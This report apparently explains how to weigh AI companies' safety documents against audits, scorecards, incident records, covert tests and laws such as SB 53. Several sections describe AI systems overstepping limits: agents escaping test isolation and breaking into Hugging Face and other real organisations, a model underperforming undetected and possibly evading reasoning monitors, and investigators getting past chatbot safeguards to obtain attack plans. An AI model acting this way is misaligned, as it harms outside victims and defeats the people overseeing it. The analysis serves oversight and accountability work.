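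Anthropic removed nothing from the review and did not use its veto. METR was free to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. Its description of the review process doesn't mention payment, which, given the Gujarat case, is one of the first things a reader should ask about.

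METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

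METR noted at the top of its post that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had the right to approve the post. OpenAI approved it even though METR admitted how unsettled the measurement was, which is mildly reassuring about how OpenAI uses that right. But readers see only the reviews that companies allow to appear, so a buyer or official could ask whether a company has ever refused to let a reviewer publish.

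### What employees may tell a reviewer

Reviewers also rely on employees to explain documents and mention problems that nobody wrote down. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the fall of 2026, which raised the question of how freely employees can do this.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. A week later, both sides gave public accounts, which are described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

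OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

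Outsiders can't settle this, because they don't know what the researchers shared or which rule OpenAI thinks they broke. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something confidential. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which is the part that matters to readers of safety documents. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell the next reviewer less. Readers can ask whether the company wrote down its rules for talking to reviewers before the review began, and whether the reviewer could interview staff without a manager present.

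### How deep an audit goes

The word "audit" can mean anything from two weeks of prompting a model to years of inspecting a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor could know. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What could still go unnoticed | Estimated cost |
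|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks | One system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
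| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, continuously | All models and their inner workings, and any decision the auditor wants to look into | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

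The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. An AAL-1 audit that finds nothing wrong mostly shows that one system had no glaring faults, and the auditor has to take much of what the company says on trust.

Brundage and colleagues want the higher levels to cover whole companies, because an accurate audit of one product can mislead customers about the company that makes it. The company may run internal models with wider permissions than the public one, or loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. It may also protect its public service well but guard the model's weights less carefully against theft.

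The January 2026 paper "Frontier AI Auditing" describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice and cites an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report as one of the first examples. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. METR's two reviews seem closest to AAL-1. METR received non-public information for both, but each review covered a narrow question and relied partly on the company's own answers.

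Some later work has been broader. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR specified the four weeks the assessment covered and stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the result. In October 2026, METR reported that its reviewers, with the help of deep access, had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

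Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it hardly makes the scale less useful. Whatever a company calls a review, a reader can apply the scale by checking the review's length and the reviewers' access against the table.

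### Auditing a company against its own rules

A compliance review of a safety framework checks whether a company did what its framework requires. Brundage and colleagues include this among an auditor's main tasks. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. The auditor might then be able to say that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model.

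Such a review could resolve disputes that outsiders can't. Messages and drafts from before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex might show whether OpenAI's staff already read the disputed clause as applying only to models with long-range autonomy. A reviewer at Google could have confirmed when the company ran its additional evaluations of Deep Think and what the results were.

Anthropic's policy similarly lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. The option to request a review gives readers little assurance about a report if the Trust didn't use it.

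Critics can object that an audit against weak rules certifies very little. An auditor would struggle to find xAI in breach of its promise that it "may" shut down a system temporarily. Compliance reviews might also encourage companies to write vaguer rules, since those are harder to break. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. About 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the experiment. Making auditors more honest reduced pollution there because accurate reports could lead to expensive penalties.

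Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. They also want auditors to judge companies against the law and the industry's best practices, and to choose their own measures where the company's are poor. METR showed that this is possible in its review of Anthropic, where it rated the quality of the argument separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion.

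Even a review against weak rules would show whether staff follow the written policy. Responsible Care and the Nimrod show that readers can't assume they do. But the review wouldn't show that the policy is enough to keep anyone safe, so an auditor should print each rule beside its verdict. Readers could then see whether "compliant" means the company met a numerical limit or merely considered doing something.

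### What outside scorecards can tell

Organizations that grade AI companies from outside have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The companies neither choose nor pay them and can't veto what they publish, but they see very little that isn't public. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators up to June 3.

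| Company | Grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. More careful companies may be more willing to answer. Answering may also raise a company's grade, because it gives the experts more to credit and because taking part is one of the indicators. That indicator could hardly explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but the survey could easily have decided the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart.

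Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents and survey answers, so the grades have much the same limits as the scores Stelling and colleagues gave to framework texts. Meta, for example, rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. In the same edition, Meta is also criticized for weakening its promise to pause and for enforcing an agreement that restricts what a former insider may say. A company can therefore rise in the ranking by publishing better documents while critics see its conduct getting worse in other respects. Some indicators do use evidence beyond the company's documents, including independent benchmarks, records of serious incidents and the company's treatment of whistleblowers.

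The institute's campaigning on AI risk also influences what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which concerns the company's policy position more than its testing. The panel is independent of the companies, but one member founded the advocacy group Encode. Encode's Nathan Calvin rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The institute publishes the averages but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a score.

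Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, and a score of 2.30 would have kept it at C+. Large differences and trends are more informative, especially because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. Readers can also easily check whether a document is missing. For example, the institute found that DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full safety framework.

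A buyer may find the evidence behind the grades more useful than the grades. The institute prints this evidence in an appendix, company by company, along with the survey questions. A hospital or ministry considering one of the nine companies can find the items on which the company disclosed nothing and ask about them before signing a contract.

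## Comparing documents with incidents and covert tests

Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Incidents and covert tests provide more independent evidence, because a company doesn't choose when its safeguards fail or what an undercover investigator types. To compare the two, a reader can take the latest document the company published before the event and list its claims about containment (keeping a model inside its test environment) or about refusing harmful requests. Beside each claim, the reader can note what happened, when it began, who noticed and how long that took.

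A document's claim can be fairly compared with an incident only if both involve the same model with the same safeguards switched on. The comparison should also use the latest account of the incident, because companies revise their first reports. Both points matter for the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and it meant to keep the models off the open internet. Some reached it anyway and broke into outside systems, mainly to find answers to tasks they could not solve. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, was the worst affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

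According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, although they are supposed to work separately |
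| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team sees signs of both problems in late May |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes its repairs, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
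| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorized internet access and the investigation that uncovered the whole problem. Some staff had seen parts of it in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' messages to one another. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI contacted the company, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement.

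OpenAI dated its GPT-5.6 system card July 9, the day after the agents regained internet access and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. The card found that the new models overstepped users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, a tendency the break-in also showed. But few readers would have expected from this finding that the models would break into another company.

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment". The phrase describes what the engineers intended to build, but agents had already found ways around the isolation more than once.

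OpenAI had tested the models without many of the protections in its public products, to measure the most they could do. In a test it built afterward, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what ChatGPT users face and much stronger evidence about how OpenAI ran its internal tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

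Some of the changes OpenAI has announced are specific enough to check. It now requires models' reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff could let the test continue without ruling anything out. An outside reviewer with access to the alert log could check whether staff follow the new rule.

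### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It began the search and stopped all such tests on July 23, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Each test's instructions to the model described a simulation without internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied them.

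The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed it. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the intrusions either. In one case, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

Here the false claim about containment was in the test instructions, and Anthropic's staff also believed it. An auditor who read only the instructions would have concluded that the tests were isolated. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet connection beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

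After more work, Anthropic withdrew much of its first explanation.

| July 30 account | Later assessment |
|---|---|
| Three incidents, the earliest in April | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
| Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation | Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief, despite considerable evidence against it |
| Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | The models showed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness |
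| The newest model stopped once it recognized that its target was real | It may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns |

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran the model from points in the middle of the incident. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it was wrong to describe what the model believed based only on the model's own statements.

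The correction counts in Anthropic's favor, as did its earlier admissions about missed deadlines. It also shows that a company's first explanation of an incident deserves little weight. Anthropic took a week to establish that its models had broken into real systems, and that finding held up. It took much longer to explain why they did it, and its first explanation was more favorable to the company than the corrected one.

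Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But the company says its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had conflicting signs of whether the setting was real and no solution within the permitted scope. Unsolvable tasks also contributed to the incident at OpenAI. The 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

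Anthropic has since added tests of this situation, monitors that can block actions as they happen, and requirements for outside companies that run its unreleased models. It also tried a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact. That monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. METR is now investigating the incidents under an agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Such written permission should reduce staff's uncertainty about what they may tell a reviewer, which the dismissals at OpenAI may have increased.

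### Covert tests of chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies in advance. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties or one meant to cause economic harm. All four produced usable plans, each in under 12 hours. Their safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them.

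The report became public on November 18. GAO notes that the information in the plans was not new, though the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

The companies' own refusal results look much better. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.979 on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, which means that about 98% of its answers contained nothing disallowed. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests. These results can be accurate and GAO's can be too, because a persistent user makes many requests. If 2.1% of requests succeeded and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

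> 1 − 0.979⁵⁰ ≈ 65%

This is only an illustration, because real attempts affect one another and a single disallowed answer is much less than a complete plan. OpenAI also runs its refusal tests without the product's outer safeguards, whereas GAO's investigators succeeded with those safeguards in place. A school or an employer therefore can't learn from a refusal score what a determined person could get out of the product in an afternoon.

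A specific warning can be more useful than a high score. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely than Opus 4.6 to accept an innocent-sounding reason for a request and then give detailed answers. Readers of that disclosure had reason to expect a covert tester to succeed more often than the refusal rates suggest.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. On violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of the model used in ChatGPT, originally scored 0.913, then 0.959 after a May update and 0.967 after a June update. The share of bad answers fell from 8.7% to 3.3%. But GPT-5.5's higher score in April had not ruled out a result like GAO's, so GAO would have to repeat the test to find out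 whether the same investigators would now fail.

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots and found that the results differed widely between products. GAO's report can't show such differences because GAO tested each chatbot once and did not disclose which one produced which plan. If some chatbots hold up much better than others under equally hard testing, the companies with weaker products can't blame the test alone by arguing that a hard enough one will defeat any chatbot. A buyer should also look for results on the particular product, since a finding about "AI chatbots" may not apply to it.

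### Why a few failures do not give a rate

GAO's four successes show that skilled investigators could get a usable plan from each chatbot. They don't show how often such an effort would succeed, since one success in one try is compatible with a success rate as low as about 5%. They also don't show how often ordinary conversations end in dangerous help. Covert testing is a good way to discover a weakness but a poor way to estimate how common it is, because testers keep going until they find a failure.

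How much a single failure matters depends on the claim. One failure disproves a claim that safeguards prevent a kind of misuse, but it hardly affects a claim that they stop 98% of difficult requests.

Anthropic's incidents show that two honestly reported figures can differ widely. In July, the company reported finding six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In a later simulation of the circumstances behind the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

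The first figure is low partly because few runs had a model facing a real target with no permitted way to finish its task. The second measures what the models do in that situation. A company that plans to let an agent work unsupervised on unfamiliar systems needs the second figure and an estimate of how often its agent will meet such a situation. Neither figure is precise, since Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant records and the company is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real-world behavior.

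### How disclosure makes companies look worse

The public learns of an incident inside a company only if someone finds it and someone discloses it:

> reported incidents = actual incidents × share found × share disclosed

Suppose a careful company has five incidents, finds 80% of them and discloses all it finds. The public hears of four. A careless company has 20, finds 10% and discloses half of those, so the public hears of one. Judged by public records, the careless company would look safer, although it had four times as many incidents.

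Anthropic's cases could easily have gone unreported. The first victims it contacted had noticed nothing, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Other companies that run similar tests but have announced no incidents may have had none, may not have looked, or may have kept them quiet. Scorecards that use records of serious incidents, as the AI Safety Index does, risk rewarding companies that don't look for incidents or don't disclose them.

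A lack of reported incidents is informative only when the company describes how it searched for them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records, deliberately chosen to cover much more than cybersecurity tests. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This suggests that the method works, though four cases are a small test of it. A buyer or official can ask any AI company whether it has done a comparable search, what the search covered and whether it would have caught the incidents already known.

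The reasons for disclosing also affect how much credit a company deserves. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI identified itself, so staying silent would have been risky. But OpenAI did more than it had to. In August it published a technical report that included the alert its staff had misjudged, and it allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to publish their own findings. Anthropic faced less outside pressure in July because nobody had traced the intrusions to its models. The disclosures also had consequences, as Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

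Both companies still decide for themselves what is serious enough to report. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test, but these govern what happens inside the company. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behavior between system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. If the criteria are public and specific, outsiders will be able to tell whether a month without a report means nothing reportable happened.

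### Weighing an incident against the document

An incident changes estimates of how dangerous the system is and how far to trust the company's documents. How much each estimate should change depends on whether the company had said such an incident could not happen, had not mentioned it, or had warned of it.

| What the company had published | Trust in its documents | Estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
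| A denial, or a claim that such an event was very unlikely | Falls sharply | Rises sharply for anyone who believed the company |
| Nothing about it | Falls, especially if the company could have foreseen the risk | Rises |
| A specific warning of about the right severity | Stays the same or rises | Changes little for anyone who had already taken the warning into account |

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a company's risk assessments are reliable, which means odds of 4 to 1. The company has called a certain kind of incident very unlikely. The reader thinks it has a 1% chance of happening if the assessments are reliable and a 10% chance if they are not. Then it happens:

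> new odds = 4 × (0.01 ÷ 0.10) = 0.4, or about 29% confidence

If the company had instead warned of a 10% chance of the incident, and the reader thought the incident equally likely whether or not the assessments were reliable, the reader's confidence would stay at 80% after it occurred. The harm to the victims would be the same, but the document would have informed readers of the risk.

A warning deserves this credit only if it could have turned out wrong. The statement that no safeguard is perfect is consistent with any incident, so it doesn't predict a particular one. The warning also has to match the severity of what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic had both described the kind of behavior that led to the July incidents, but neither had prepared readers for models that would break into real organizations, so those cases fall between an omission and a warning. For GAO's results, readers had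 something closer to a warning they could have acted on, at least from OpenAI, which had published a failure rate above zero for difficult requests.

OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, but the tests continued into July. However candid the company's system cards were, they don't excuse that delay. The delay is evidence about how the company responds to danger, and it should lower confidence in any safety claim that depends on staff acting quickly.

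The company's next assessment can then show whether it has learned from the event. Anthropic, for instance, raised its rating of alignment risk after the disclosures. If a company repeats its old rating after a serious incident, customers can ask which part of its earlier reasoning already accounted for it.

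## Reading documents written to satisfy the law

OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much to tell the public about their July incidents. California no longer leaves all such decisions to companies. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and made publishing a safety framework a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the bill would formalize practices that many leading companies already followed.

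Publishing a framework therefore no longer sets careful companies apart, but the state can now penalize a company for not following its own framework. That should make each definite promise more believable, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

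| Duty | What the company still decides | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The thresholds, tests and safeguards | The public |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarizing the risk assessments and their results | How much detail to give | The public; a system card can serve as the report |
| Summarize the risks from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The method and, within reason, the schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
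| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first | State or other authorities; the public gets anonymized totals each year from 2027 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework | What to say at all | Anyone who reads the statement |

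The law requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but it sets no minimum for any of them. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

A company can still weaken the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This rule would have helped anyone comparing versions of Anthropic's policy, although it applies only to the document a company uses to comply with the law.

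Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Earlier drafts were stricter. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own rules, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internally used models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

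Without audits, the state has no routine way to check whether a company complies. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees may take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took the same concerns to METR would have to look for protection elsewhere.

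### How New York and the European Union differ

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois also rely on published frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In New York, as in California, companies write the rules they must follow. New York gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and provides for an oversight office within its financial regulator.

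The European Union specifies more of the content. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign still write their own frameworks and decide how much risk is acceptable. But they have to consider four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

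European officials can also check the documents against the models they describe. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test a model. The public may see less than officials do. OpenAI, for instance, describes its published framework as a summary of the one it keeps for European purposes.

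### A voluntary policy beside a legal one

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one written to satisfy the law. A reader who finds a reassuring promise should check which one it comes from.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and express what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from legal requirements.

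Anthropic's voluntary policy then in force required a specific package of safeguards, ASL-3, before the release of a model able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. According to Gallagher, the legal framework is significantly thinner: it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to reducing risk. If Gallagher is right, the state would find it hard to penalize Anthropic under the framework for releasing such a model without the ASL-3 filters.

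Anthropic also wrote in December that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", referring to transparency practices. Two months later it openly announced a new policy that dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary document. This didn't contradict the earlier statement, but anyone who took that statement to cover all of Anthropic's safety policy was mistaken.

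OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its official framework under SB 53. It still uses the older Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
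| Highest level for cyberattacks | Critical: the model can attack well-defended systems largely on its own | Tier 3: almost the same definition |
| Consequence of reaching that level | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before deployment | None specific to the tier; OpenAI applies "appropriate" safeguards and does not deploy the model if the remaining risk exceeds what it accepts |
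| Loss of control | No assessment under that name, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls mostly exploratory |

The row on consequences shows most clearly how a legal duty can change a text. The two documents define the highest cyber level almost identically, but only the voluntary framework ties it to a particular action. An outsider could try to show that OpenAI developed a Critical model without sufficient safeguards, but would find it much harder to show that its safeguards for a Tier 3 model were not "appropriate".

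OpenAI's legal framework is stricter in other ways. Its threshold for a severe disaster is much lower, using the same figures as SB 53, and it adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks the company must consider. The law therefore required OpenAI to write about more risks, but not to say precisely what it would do about them.

The law can also apply to what a company says about its voluntary policies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break SB 53 by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy, but probably not by departing from the policy and saying so.

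### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of ignoring its new legal framework and violating SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had launched a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full release in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for all three give no risk tier in any of the framework's four categories.

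OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance but did not explain why the tiers were missing. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document described how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

Whether the accusation holds depends on what OpenAI promised, and its framework is worded more loosely than the accusation implies. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". For harmful manipulation, it defines no tiers and says that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand. Nor does OpenAI explicitly say in the framework that it will publish a tier for each model.

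Two other passages support the Midas Project's argument. OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it documents the results in a report for each model. SB 53 requires companies to publish a summary of the assessments they carried out under their framework, including the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers, they seem to be results that belong in that summary. If it didn't, it would have to argue that assigning them was not appropriate or practicable for three releases in a row.

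Readers lost more in some categories than in others. They lost very little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical and the definition of Critical nearly matches Tier 3. The High level for biological weapons similarly corresponds to Tier 2, which covers meaningful help for novices with known threats.

The omission matters most for loss of control, where readers can't infer the tier from another rating. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI had found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, and was investigating signs that the model could evade monitoring. Readers of the card therefore had some of the evidence but not OpenAI's conclusion about whether Astra had reached Tier 2.

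Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules and are only required to follow them. But three violations at the maximum penalty would cost $3 million, which is trivial for a company valued at $730 billion, according to Gallagher. The state could do more by saying whether a company may publish a set of tiers and then leave them out of its reports. It has not publicly brought a case over the missing tiers.

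### Why the law did not cover the July incidents

SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", and the definition is narrow. An event qualifies in one of four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
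- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Any argument that the incident had to be reported would rest mainly on the fact that the agents got around OpenAI's controls. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

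On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

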